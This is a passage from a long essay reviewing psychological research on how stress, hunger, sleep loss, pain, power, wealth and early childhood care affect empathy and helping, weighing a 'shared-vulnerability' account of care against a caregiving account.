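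Other research has found the reverse. *(State) empathy* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who had just been through a stressful test found a third person's pain more unpleasant, and another in which stress increased the anterior insula's response to others' pain in men. The source of the stress could explain the disagreement, since the McGill students were stressed by the person whose pain they might have shared and these volunteers by a test, but nobody has compared the two situations directly.

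The McGill experiment goes no further than step 3, since nobody had a chance to help.

### Hunger

Earlier studies of hunger and generosity had mixed results. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* cites one in which hungry people were less inclined to donate to charity and another that linked sugary drinks to less support for social welfare.

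Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues (2019), in *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality*, ran four studies with 795 people, mostly German students. In the first two, nobody ate after ten in the evening, and the next day the researchers fed a random half of the students before they played for money. In the third, students rated their hunger during a lecture. In the fourth, the researchers stopped people outside a cafeteria either before or after lunch.

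| What people did | Hungry | Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid into a shared pot (out of €8, first study) | €4.52 | €3.74 |
| Paid into a shared pot (out of €10, second study) | €5.73 | €6.04 |
| Chose to rely on a partner's cooperation | 97% | 81% |
| Offered money to a partner who could refuse it (out of €10) | €4.49 | €4.76 |
| Gave money to a powerless stranger (out of €6) | €2.60 | €2.67 |
| Gave packs of nuts to a powerless stranger (out of 10) | 5.19 | 5.39 |
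| Volunteered for a future study without pay | 45% | 47% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Across all the tasks in which the other person had no influence on the result, hungry people were less generous by about a tenth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.108). In the other tasks, they were if anything slightly more cooperative (*d* = −0.076).

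Most people expect a much larger effect. The researchers told another 197 people that participants who had eaten lunch gave away €2.67 and asked them to guess what hungry participants gave. The average guess was €1.96, and 79 per cent believed that hunger makes people more selfish.

Hunger did not clearly make people more or less willing to give away food. However, the givers could not recognise hunger in the recipient, an anonymous participant who had shown no sign of it.

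Nobody in these studies had gone without food for longer than a night and a morning. In 1944, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota began a much harsher experiment, in which 36 men lived on about half their usual food for six months. The men were conscientious objectors who had volunteered to help doctors learn how to treat starving people after the war. They lost about a quarter of their weight, thought constantly about food, and became irritable and withdrawn. By then they may have felt little sympathy for anyone, but most of them stayed to the end of an experiment they had joined partly to help strangers.

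Famine can have a stronger effect. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of Uganda during a famine in the 1960s and described people who took food from their own parents and children. Other researchers have disputed his account. Decades later, in better times, Cathryn Townsend and colleagues tested the Ik and found them about as generous as people elsewhere. If Turnbull was right, starvation rather than Ik culture was probably the cause.

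### Sleep

Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, asked volunteers how willing they would be to help in various situations, once after being kept awake all night and once after a normal night's sleep. Of the 23 with usable answers, 78 per cent were less willing to help after the sleepless night. The effect was large (*d* = 1.05), and people were less willing to help friends and colleagues as well as strangers.

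In a second study, 136 people kept sleep diaries for four days. They were less willing to help after nights when they spent more of their time in bed awake. The number of hours they slept made no clear difference.

Both of those studies asked people what they would do, but the third used records of more than three million donations to an American charity website. In the week when the clocks went forward and people lost an hour of sleep, donations were about 10 per cent smaller than in the surrounding weeks. The study found no drop in the autumn, when the clocks went back, or in Arizona and Hawaii, which don't change their clocks. But the estimate for those two states is so uncertain that a drop of the same size could have gone undetected. *The new science of sleep* (2024) reports that people who sleep an hour less are also less likely to volunteer, sign petitions or vote.

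Tired people may be less helpful because they think less about others, not because they choose to put themselves first. In the first study's scans, sleep loss reduced activity in a network of brain regions used to work out what others think and need, and people with larger reductions tended to lose more willingness to help (*r* = 0.42). The change in helping was unrelated to activity in regions that usually respond to others' suffering. If this is right, lack of sleep weakens step 2, and the woman at the bus stop might never think about her coat.

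### Ongoing pain

The experiments with placebos and paracetamol suggested that people feel less for others when their own pain is dulled. People in severe pain may also feel less for others, if the pain leaves them little attention for anyone else.

Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 people with chronic pain after a spinal cord injury with 15 healthy people. On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the injured group scored lower for empathic concern (16.7 vs. 20.4) and perspective taking (16.4 vs. 20.6), but not for personal distress. Injured people who had found their pain more unpleasant about eight months earlier reported less empathic concern (*r* = −0.62). The link with pain in the past week was weaker and not significant (*r* = −0.29).

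The researchers also asked both groups to sort pictures of a hand as painful or harmless as quickly as they could. The injured people took 942 milliseconds to recognise a needle as painful, and the healthy group took 790. Galli and colleagues interpret this as a weaker reaction to another person's pain, but people who respond slowly can still care.

This study can't show that pain reduced anyone's concern, because the injured group differed from the healthy group in many ways besides pain, including paralysis and its effects on their lives. People with the same injury but no pain would have made a better comparison. An earlier study by Guadagni and colleagues even found higher perspective taking in people with spinal injuries, although it did not measure their pain. Galli's study also didn't test whether people would help anyone. Someone who reports less concern because she is tired of other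 people's troubles may still look after a sick friend.

### Being in a hurry

In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. They told some students they were already late, some they were just in time and others they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The man was working with the experimenters.

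Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who were just in time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Students on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan helped more often than those with a different topic (53 compared with 29 per cent), but with only 40 students in total, this could have been chance. The figure for late students is also imprecise, since it means one student out of ten.

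The students who walked past weren't necessarily indifferent, since Darley and Batson noticed that some of them seemed anxious when they arrived. Batson and other colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1978 and found that being in a hurry stopped people from helping mainly when they believed the experimenter badly needed their data. So at least some of those who hurried past a man in trouble did so partly to avoid letting someone else down, not just for their own sake.

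### Scarcity and rivals

A volunteer who misses breakfast knows that she will eat later. People who live with shortage may go without for years, and their neighbours often want the same grass, water or work.

In 2014, Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann studied how scarcity affects people's willingness to harm others, using livestock farmers in southern Namibia. They paired farmers anonymously and let each pay a little to destroy part of the other's money, with no way to profit from it. Farmers from an area with poor pasture did so nearly twice as often as farmers from an area with better pasture. Where grass is scarce, a neighbour's larger herd may leave people's own animals hungry, and they may come to resent a neighbour's gain even when it takes nothing from them.

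The researchers chose areas where people had a similar culture and history, but they couldn't assign farmers to good or bad land. Suphanit Boonmanunt and Stephan Meier came closer to a true experiment by randomly assigning poor rice farmers in Thailand to take part either before the harvest, when money was short, or after it. The farmers tested after the harvest favoured partners from their own village when they cooperated and punished unfairness, but those tested when money was short did not.

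Lack of money might also weaken empathy directly. In 2023, Wanchen Li, Jing Meng and Fang Cui reported that volunteers responded less to other people's pain when the researchers made them feel short of resources. That feeling lasted for only part of an experiment, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of poverty, which can also make people depend on one another.

### Why the results differ

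Who needs the help matters a good deal. In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (2026) put 121 adults through the speech and arithmetic test, then had them play for money with other participants and with members of the panel that had judged them. On average, they shared in 2.83 of four rounds with other participants but in only 2.27 with the panel. However, every participant had taken the stressful test, and people might treat a cold, silent judge worse than a fellow student even without stress.

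Stressed people may also treat friends and strangers differently. In a 2015 experiment on social discounting, which Margittai (2018) later followed up, researchers asked men how much money they would give up for people at different social distances. Shortly after a stressful test, men became more generous towards those closest to them but not towards distant acquaintances.

Shortage can give people a reason to help their neighbours or to compete with them. Häusser and colleagues mention small societies in which people share more when food is scarce, because a hunter who comes home with nothing relies on others for his next meal and so has a reason to want them to do well. The Namibian farmers had no such reason, because they were competing for grass and a neighbour who used less of it left more for them.

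The severity of the need also matters. Most people can miss breakfast or give a speech without becoming noticeably more selfish, whereas Keys's volunteers withdrew from one another after months of hunger. But a longer or stronger need doesn't always do more harm, since one bad night's sleep seems to reduce willingness to help more than one missed meal does. Perhaps people find it harder to think about others when they are tired, but can still think well when they are mildly hungry.

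### Having needs and going without

The shared-vulnerability claim is only that care comes from having needs that *can* go unmet. A well-fed person still needs food, even though her need isn't pressing. Supporters of the claim can therefore argue that if hunger or exhaustion disrupts care, this doesn't show that care has some other source. In the same way, a high fever disrupts thought even though thinking depends on the body.

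This is a fair reply, but having needs isn't enough to support the claim, because step 2 also depends on having gone without. Rousseau's kings needed food like everyone else but always had it. The claim seems to work best for people who once went without and now have enough, and having needs doesn't by itself put anyone in that position.

The reply does not save step 5 either, because that step is about giving up something one needs, and hardly any of these experiments tested that. The stressed men gave away small change and the tired donors gave money, so neither group gave up what it was short of. The experiment with nuts came closest. People who had not yet had lunch gave away about half of their nuts, but they were on their way to eat.

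People sometimes give away things they are short of themselves. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived Auschwitz, remembered a few prisoners who went from hut to hut comforting others and giving away their last piece of bread. The other prisoners were starving too, so hunger can't explain why only a few gave their bread away.

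## People with power or wealth

If people learn to care about others by experiencing hardship, those who seldom experience it should care less, as Rousseau expected of kings. For example, a woman whose driver collects her from the office may never have waited for a bus on a freezing night, so she might pass a shivering man without a thought.

Researchers have looked for this effect in people with power, status or wealth, and have often confused the three. Power is control over what happens to other people. Lammers and colleagues quote a definition of it as "asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations". Status is the respect a person gets from others, and wealth is what a person owns. A prison guard has power over inmates but often little status or money, while a lottery winner may have only money.

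People with power or wealth can still be vulnerable. Money protects people from hunger and eviction but not from bereavement, and a dictator may live in constant fear of a coup.

### Feeling powerful

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some volunteers to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. The volunteers then drew a capital E on their foreheads. About a third of those who had written about having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about an eighth of the others.

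Another experiment tested whether people allow for what others don't know. Volunteers read about a colleague who had a bad meal at a restaurant someone had recommended, then sent that person a sarcastic message calling the place marvellous. The recipient didn't know the meal had been bad, so the message would probably seem sincere. Volunteers who had written about having power were more likely to assume the recipient would notice the sarcasm.

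Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, paired 118 students with strangers of the same sex and had them take turns describing something that had caused them great pain. Among listeners with a low sense of power, those whose partners were more distressed felt more distress themselves (β = 0.36) and more compassion (β = 0.31). Among listeners with a high sense of power, neither feeling rose significantly with the partner's distress (β = −0.02 and −0.19), and their heart rhythms suggested that they were calming themselves instead.

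Powerful listeners recognised their partners' distress (step 2 of the chain) about as well as the other listeners did. The correlation between a speaker's own rating of her distress and the listener's guess was 0.22 for powerful listeners and 0.24 for the rest, so neither group was very accurate. The groups differed in how much they shared the distress (step 3).

Van Kleef and colleagues measured how powerful the students felt but did not give anyone power. Students rated statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say", and a confident person might agree with that without controlling anything. Confidence or a steady temperament could therefore explain the result.

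The best-known brain study is *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014). It measured motor resonance, the tendency of similar brain networks to become active when a person acts and when she watches someone else act. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, volunteers wrote about having power, lacking it or the previous day, then watched a video of someone squeezing a rubber ball. The researchers used magnetic pulses to test the response of each volunteer's motor cortex, which was weaker in those who had written about having power than in those who had written about lacking it.

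KMUW's *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013) introduced this work to a wide audience. It included a remark by the psychologist Dacher Keltner, one of Van Kleef's co-authors, that power diminishes all varieties of empathy. The ball experiment only weakly supports so broad a claim, because nobody in the video was suffering. Mirroring another person is also different from being concerned about them, as the students with psychopathic traits showed.

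### Repeating the power experiments

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the sarcasm experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at about 20 universities. The original effect was large (*d* = 0.77) but very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.41. The effect in the replication was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10, entirely below the original interval.

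The forehead test has not replicated much better. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and adapted it for Americans and Britons online. Only the online Americans leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no effect, and the interval of 0.55 to 1.33 is too wide to exclude a modest effect.

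Lammers and colleagues, including Galinsky, replied that the writing task works only if people can easily recall having had power. Someone who struggles to think of an example may end up feeling powerless. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the failures, but it also means the task is an unreliable way to make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies that used common methods of this kind. In the first two, the methods did not significantly change how powerful people felt.

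Newer evidence partly supports the original idea. In *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, Luo and Schnall (2023) reported that powerful participants had less empathy for others' pain across five studies, though the effect depended on their personality. They add that power also reduces people's own pain. If so, power might work like the placebo painkillers in the Vienna experiments. But Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues reported in 2009 that people given power judged others' feelings more accurately. Power may well change how people respond to others, but these experiments don't establish that it generally makes them less empathetic.

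### Class, compassion and bad driving

Researchers usually measure social class by income, education and occupation, or by asking people to rank themselves in society. These measures therefore mix wealth with status, and to some extent with power.

In 2012, Jennifer Stellar and colleagues reported three studies of class and compassion. In one, 64 people watched a neutral video and one about children with cancer. Lower-class viewers felt more compassion during the cancer video, and their hearts slowed more, which often happens when people turn their attention to someone else. In another study, 106 people did stressful mock job interviews in pairs, and the lower-class participants felt more compassion for their rivals.

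In 2010, Paul Piff and colleagues found that people who ranked themselves lower in society gave an anonymous partner more when dividing ten points. In a later experiment, lower-class participants did more to help a distressed partner, but the difference disappeared when everyone first watched a short film about children in poverty. Like the offenders whom researchers asked to empathise, the richer participants could apparently feel concern but needed a prompt.

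Piff's 2012 paper, on rule-breaking, attracted even more attention. Observers at a junction near San Francisco watched whether drivers waited their turn. Roughly 30 per cent of drivers in the most expensive-looking cars cut in front of others, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in the cheapest. At a pedestrian crossing, nearly half of the drivers in the most expensive cars failed to stop, while all of those in the cheapest stopped. But a car is a poor guide to its driver's wealth, and the observers judged the cars by eye.

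All seven studies in the paper supported its hypothesis. The psychologist Gregory Francis pointed out the same year that this was suspicious, because with samples of that size, some of the studies should have failed by chance even if the effect was real. Minah Jung and colleagues repeated the two traffic studies in 2023 and did not find that drivers of expensive cars behaved worse.

In *Social class affects neural empathic responses*, Varnum, Blais and colleagues (2015) found that people of higher socioeconomic status had weaker brain responses to faces in pain but described themselves as more empathetic. They suggest that these people may not realise they have less empathy. Equally, the brain measure may have little to do with how they treat others, so we need evidence about their behaviour to settle the question.

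### Larger tests of generosity

*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used large, representative samples from several countries and found that higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. They also volunteered more, helped more in everyday life (in a sample of 3,902) and were more generous in a trust game. Most of these results rely on self-reports, and richer people may exaggerate their good deeds.

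James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided that problem in a 2021 study by putting envelopes addressed to other people through doors in a Dutch city. Each envelope visibly contained either cash or a payment card that was useless to the finder. The households didn't know they were in an experiment. Rich households returned the envelopes substantially more often than poor ones.

The points game result is also in doubt. *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, 2026) lists several studies that, like Piff's, found more helping among lower-class people, but it also cites two preregistered replications of his work by Angelos Stamos and colleagues that found no significant effect.

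The latest meta-analysis, *Social class and prosociality* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), combined 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher-class people were very slightly more prosocial (*r* = 0.065, interval 0.055 to 0.075). Of two people picked at random, the one from the higher class would be more prosocial about 52 times in 100. The correlation was stronger for behaviour (0.079) than for intentions (0.039). It fell to 0.016 when people acted in private, which suggests that higher-class people are generous partly to be seen.

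Stark and colleagues reanalysed 245 of these studies to see whether the kind of help mattered. They separated help for someone the helper deals with directly, such as caring for a relative or sharing money with a partner, from help at a distance, such as donating or formal volunteering.

| | Helper deals directly with the person | Helper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Help costs money | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.12 |
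| Help costs no money | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.08 |

None of the numbers are negative, so none show lower-class people helping more. Stark and colleagues think that poorer people do feel a stronger pull to help face to face, but that lack of time and money cancels it out in most real situations. That is possible, but the studies closest to the example of the woman and the shivering man, where helping is direct and costs no money, show almost no relationship between class and helping.

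### What the same gift costs

None of this shows that rich people *care* more, because the same gift is a smaller sacrifice for them. Economists often assume that the value of money rises with its logarithm, so the cost of giving up an amount *g* from an income *y* is

cost = ln *y* − ln(*y* − *g*)

For a household with €1,500 a month, giving up €20 is a loss of 0.0134 on this scale. For one with €6,000, the loss is 0.0033, about a quarter as much. If both households care equally about the owner of a lost envelope, the richer one is still more likely to send back the cash.

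Andreoni and his colleagues made a similar argument in an earlier analysis of their experiment. After they accounted for the pressures of poverty and the greater value of money to poor households, rich and poor people seemed to care about the owner equally. This result depends on their economic model, but it could plausibly explain the meta-analysis too. Class seems to affect how much people can afford to give more than how much they care.

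### Needing other people

People with power or money may respond less to others because they need other people less. A poor family may rely on neighbours for childcare, repairs and small loans, whereas a rich one can use its own money. Some theorists therefore expect poorer people to be more prosocial, since they live with more threat and uncertainty and have to maintain networks of mutual aid (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025).

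Van Kleef and colleagues prefer an explanation of this kind. Powerful listeners in their study were less interested in making friends with their partners (β = −0.27), and once the researchers accounted for this, the less powerful listeners' feelings no longer rose with their partners' distress. But the students rated their interest in friendship after the conversations, so feeling compassion for their partners may have made them more interested in friendship.

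If dependence explains the difference, the poor family's help may be more like the farmer maintaining his tractor than like care, and it could stop once the family can pay someone else.

### Goals and selection

Power also makes it easier for people to do what they already wanted. In 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh seated students in either a professor's large chair or a visitor's chair, then let them choose how much of a shared set of exercises to take on. Among students in the professor's chair, those who generally responded to other people's needs took on more, and those who expected something in return for a favour took on less. If this is right, the average effect of power depends on who has it.

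Callous people may also be better at getting power, in which case power would not have made them callous. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders (the correlation was below 0.1). Selection is even less of a factor in childhood wealth, because children don't earn their parents' income. Wu and colleagues found the same small positive link between class and prosociality in children as in adults.

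Status seems to work differently from power. Steven Blader, Aiwa Shirako and Ya-Ru Chen reported in 2016 that people with high status took others' perspectives more, while people with power took them less. One reason may be that status depends on other people's respect, so those who want to keep it have to attend to others. Studies that combine respect, money and control could therefore miss opposing effects.

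### How safe they felt

Few of these studies measured whether participants felt protected from harm, although the prediction depends on it. A student who spends five minutes writing about the time she captained a team still knows she can fall ill or fail her exams. A defender of the shared-vulnerability claim can reply that rich people, too, remain vulnerable enough to care, but must then give up the prediction that people with more protection care less.

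Stark and colleagues came closest to testing that prediction, using a German survey with 16,368 sets of answers from 8,525 people. Respondents rated how far they agreed that the way their life was going depended on themselves. Lower-class people agreed slightly less, and people who agreed less spent slightly more time looking after someone in need of care. Stark and colleagues interpret the answers as a measure of interdependence, but people who feel that their life is outside their control may feel exposed to harm rather than interdependent.

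This fits the claim, but the effect is tiny. For each one-point rise on the class scale, the time people spent on care fell through this route by 0.003 hours per working day, or about 11 seconds. The causation may also run the other way, since a woman who spends her evenings nursing a sick parent has good reason to feel that she has little control over her life.

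## Children with and without steady care

A newborn has almost no power or money, and she will die within days if nobody looks after her. If vulnerability were enough to make someone care about others, every baby would grow up to do so, however adults treated her.

The main rival explanation, the caregiving account, is that human concern grew out of the systems mammals use to look after their young. On this account, the woman at the bus stop helps the shivering man because he looks helpless, as a crying baby does, and she needn't know what cold is like. Many supporters of the account add that a child's own experience of being looked after shapes how her concern develops.

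### Care that began with offspring

The psychologist Stephanie Preston set out the evolutionary part of the account in a 2013 review, *The origins of altruism in offspring care*. She focused on help that people give because they notice someone's distress or need. As *Compassion* explains, she excluded help given for strategic reasons or to follow a norm, and traced the rest to the way animals retrieve their young after detecting their distress calls.

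Much of Preston's evidence comes from rats. A female that has never given birth usually avoids pups, but giving birth or spending time around pups makes her approach them. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes the brain circuits involved, which overlap with those for reward and respond to hormones such as oxytocin. These circuits can also lead animals to protect young that aren't their own. In 1969, W. E. Wilsoncroft gave mother rats a bar that delivered a pup each time they pressed it, and some pressed it and carried pups to the nest hundreds of times. Preston thinks a similar system explains why people rush into burning buildings to save strangers.

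Caregiving can also continue when the one being cared for no longer has feelings to share. Some animals keep carrying a dead infant long after it has begun to decompose, a behavior that *Why Care* describes as a possible by-product of the bond between mother and young.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland's version, in *Braintrust* (2011), is closer to the shared-vulnerability claim. Every animal needs brain circuits for looking after itself, which make hunger, cold and danger feel bad. Churchland argues that in mammals evolution modified these circuits so that a mother also feels bad when her young are hungry or out of reach, and that this concern later spread to mates, relatives and friends. So a mother's concern for her baby relies on circuits that serve her own needs, but the baby's hunger bothers her because evolution connected it to her motives.

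The primatologist Frans de Waal and Preston also linked self-simulation to parental care in *Mammalian empathy* (2017). They argued that seeing another's state activates the observer's own representation of that state, and that this ability probably evolved in the context of parental care.

The two accounts still lead to different predictions. If people feel concern because they recognise their own condition in someone else, they should feel most for those who resemble them, whereas if concern comes from caregiving, they should feel most for the young and helpless, even those quite unlike them. The shared-vulnerability claim is about how vulnerable the person who might care is, while the caregiving account is mostly about how vulnerable the one who needs care is.

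### Four versions of Kayla

In 2005, Batson and his colleagues compared similarity with nurturance. They asked female students to read an article, supposedly written for the university newspaper, about a volunteer who helped Kayla do exercises after Kayla had badly broken her leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a five-year-old dog or a four-month-old puppy. The rest of the story was the same.

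The readers rated the student as more like themselves than the child was, and far more so than either dog, but they felt the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the adult dog and 4.84 for the puppy. In his essay for the National Humanities Center, Batson concluded that our concern for strangers depends on how much they resemble children rather than how much they resemble us.

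The result is stronger evidence against the similarity explanation than for the nurturance explanation. A puppy is more like a baby than an adult dog is, but the puppy scored slightly lower. Readers may also have thought the student needed less sympathy because she understood what had happened to her and could ask for help.

Jack Levin and colleagues at Northeastern University got a similar result with fictional victims of violence. AAHA's *None of them had it coming* (2017) reports that the researchers predicted the victim's age would matter and the species would not. Adult humans received less empathy than children, puppies or adult dogs. Levin suggested that people see even a grown dog as dependent. But the human infant received the most empathy, which the researchers explained, according to Faunalytics' *Comparing Reactions To Human And Dog Suffering*, by the infant being both vulnerable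 and similar to the participants. If they are right, similarity also increases empathy.

People seem to distinguish helplessness from cuteness. In *"Parental" responses to human infants (and puppy dogs)*, participants found babies and puppies about equally cute, but rated the babies as more vulnerable (about 8.7 versus 6.8) and had a stronger desire to protect them (7.3 versus about 6.3).

Helplessness also affects what people give. In *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* (2023), participants donated more to charities for newborns than to charities for adults. They gave more for children who needed long-term care than for adults who would die without rescue. Newborns can't return a favour, so hope of repayment is an unlikely motive. But donors may also think that a baby has more years to lose or can't be blamed for its troubles, and neither reason has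 much to do with parental instinct.

Concern may have two parts, sympathy and tenderness. In *Tenderness and sympathy* (2011), David Lishner, Batson and Elizabeth Huss found that people felt sympathy mainly for someone with a current need, and tenderness mainly for someone vulnerable, whether or not anything was wrong. Someone watching a healthy baby sleep may feel tender without feeling sorry for it. The shared-vulnerability claim explains tenderness less well, because the sleeping baby isn't feeling any distress that the observer could share.

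Batson and de Waal disagreed about this in the comments on Batson's essay. De Waal thought that another's situation moves us because it becomes partly our own. Batson replied that people feel concern for an unconscious accident victim, who feels nothing. He accepted that imagining oneself in someone's place can lead to concern, but warned that people may become so absorbed in their own reactions that they forget the other person. De Waal liked the idea of a parental origin but pointed out that it doesn't explain what animals gained by extending parental care to unrelated adults.

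### Concern in infancy

Newborns often cry when they hear other babies cry. *Rethinking empathy development in childhood and adolescence* treats this as a primitive form of shared feeling. It isn't concern, since the newborn does nothing to help the other baby and probably doesn't know whose distress it is.

Psychologists long believed that babies progressed from this contagious distress to real concern only in their second year. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues supported that timetable in 1992. They trained mothers to record how their children reacted when someone was upset, and had them act out distress, for example by pretending to be hurt. Children rarely comforted anyone soon after their first birthday, but by age two most sometimes hugged the upset person, offered a toy or fetched help.

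In 2013, Maayan Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues argued that concern begins earlier. A baby of eight or ten months who can't yet fetch a bandage may still look worried and glance from her mother's sore finger to her mother's face. When Davidov's team later followed 165 infants from the age of three months, they found signs of concern at the first visit, and few of the babies became upset themselves. It's hard to know how much a three-month-old's frown means, but because so few became upset, concern doesn't seem to grow out of personal distress, contrary to what the order of steps 3 and 4 would suggest.

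*Early empathy development* (2025) found similar reactions in Uganda and the United Kingdom, including a little comforting at nine months. But babies may feel concern for people they won't yet help. In *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy*, 33 infants expressed nearly as much concern for a stranger as for their mother (3.06 compared with 3.24), but did much less to help the stranger (1.70 compared with 2.73).

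Infants also differ before they can talk. Grossmann, Missana and Krol (2018), in *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy*, tracked the eye movements of seven-month-olds looking at faces. Those who looked longer at a fearful face at first, then turned away from it more readily, were more helpful at 14 months. Their reactions to happy and angry faces didn't predict helping. This fits Marsh's findings about fear in kidney donors. The ability to look away suggests that helpful babies notice fear without being overwhelmed by it.

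### What twins inherit and what they learn

Babies could differ because of their genes or because of how their parents treat them. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, the simplest estimates are:

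genes = 2 × (*r* for identical twins − *r* for fraternal twins)

shared environment = *r* for identical twins − genes

If helpfulness correlated at 0.60 between identical twins and at 0.40 between fraternal twins, genes would account for 40 per cent of the differences between children, and the family environment that makes twins alike would account for 20 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent would come from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

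Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin applied a more elaborate version of this method to thousands of British twins in 2006, using parents' and teachers' ratings of prosocial behaviour. At age two, genes accounted for 32 per cent of the differences on average and shared environment for 47 per cent. By seven, the figures were 61 and 3 per cent. In 2008, Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues observed how 409 pairs of young twins reacted when their mother or an experimenter pretended to be in pain. They again found that genes had more influence as the children grew older and shared environment had less.

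Callous traits are also partly inherited. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the difference between very callous seven-year-olds and other children to genes. *Why should we care about measuring callous–unemotional traits in children* notes that many of the same genes contribute to antisocial behaviour, but that callous traits also have genetic and environmental causes of their own.

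These findings are a problem for the sufficiency version, because children with the same basic needs inherit different degrees of concern. Upbringing could still matter more than the findings seem to suggest, because twin studies explain only the differences among the children in them, and very few of those children grew up without anyone to look after them. Similarly, in a country where everyone eats well, genes explain most differences in height, but a famine would still stunt children's growth. Parents can also treat two children differently, and twin studies don't count any effect of this as shared environment.

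In a study of 561 adoptive families, Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) found that toddlers behaved more callously if their biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, although those mothers hadn't raised them. But this inherited risk did not have the same effect on children whose adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them.

### Feeling safe

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why young children need a particular adult they can rely on. In 1944, he described 44 young thieves at his clinic, of whom 14 seemed to have no real affection for anyone. Twelve of the 14 had long separations from their mothers early in life, compared with 5 of the other 30. Bowlby judged the children's characters himself and knew their histories, so his expectations could have influenced the result.

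People with a secure attachment see themselves as worthy of love and expect others to help when they need it. *The Dual Function Model of Attachment Security Priming* explains that this security is fairly stable but can rise or fall temporarily, so experimenters can try to increase it. *Enhancing the "Broaden and Build" Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* describes methods such as showing volunteers a picture of a mother cradling a baby, asking them to imagine someone who comforts them, or flashing that person's name on a screen.

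Mario Mikulincer, Phillip Shaver and colleagues used such methods in five studies published in 2005. In some, volunteers watched what they believed was live video of a woman doing increasingly unpleasant tasks. She looked at gory photographs, stroked a rat and put her hand in ice water, but baulked at touching a tarantula. Volunteers who had just been reminded of someone they could rely on felt more compassion for her and were more willing to take her place.

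*Epidemiology of compassion* reports that the reminders increased compassion and altruism in all five studies. People with anxious attachment, who worry that others will abandon them, felt more personal distress but were no more compassionate or helpful.

If feeling exposed makes people care, as the shared-vulnerability claim implies, the reminders should have made people care less, since they presumably made them feel safer. Van Kleef's powerful listeners may have felt safe too, but they were less interested in their partners' friendship. Mikulincer's volunteers, by contrast, were thinking of someone who would come if they called. Feeling safe may make people more caring when it comes from trusting others, and less caring when it comes from not needing them.

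It is unclear how far to trust these experiments, because other studies that used subtle reminders to change behaviour have often failed to replicate. In *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes*, a field study of about 21,000 people, Gillath, Liese and Karantzas (2025) found that posters with security-related cues made people more likely to help. This is encouraging, but Gillath was also one of Mikulincer's co-authors in 2005, so a preregistered replication of the tarantula experiment by an independent team would be more convincing.

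In everyday life, secure attachment is modestly linked to concern for others. A 2023 meta-analysis of studies of young children by Audrey-Ann Deneault, Stuart Hammond and Sheri Madigan found that securely attached children tended to be somewhat more prosocial. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) cites another meta-analysis that linked insecure attachment to callous traits. A child's temperament could explain both results, since a baby who is easy to comfort may form a secure attachment more easily and also grow up kinder.

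### Drawing names from a hat in Bucharest

Only random assignment can separate the effects of care from those of temperament with much confidence, and nobody would deprive babies of care for an experiment. But when the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001, Romania already had many babies in institutions and hardly any foster families. The researchers recruited 56 foster families and drew lots to decide which of 136 children would live with them.

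*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of children who had lost their parents' care at or soon after birth. The researchers excluded children with serious medical conditions. Half went to foster families at an average age of 22 months, and social workers helped the foster parents respond to each child's needs. The other half stayed in institutional care at first, but local authorities could move them, and all but 13 were living in families by age 18.

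Institutions of this kind can feed and shelter babies while giving them little attention, because each staff member looks after so many. The children were vulnerable, and many of their needs went unmet. Most of them lacked a particular person who came when they cried.

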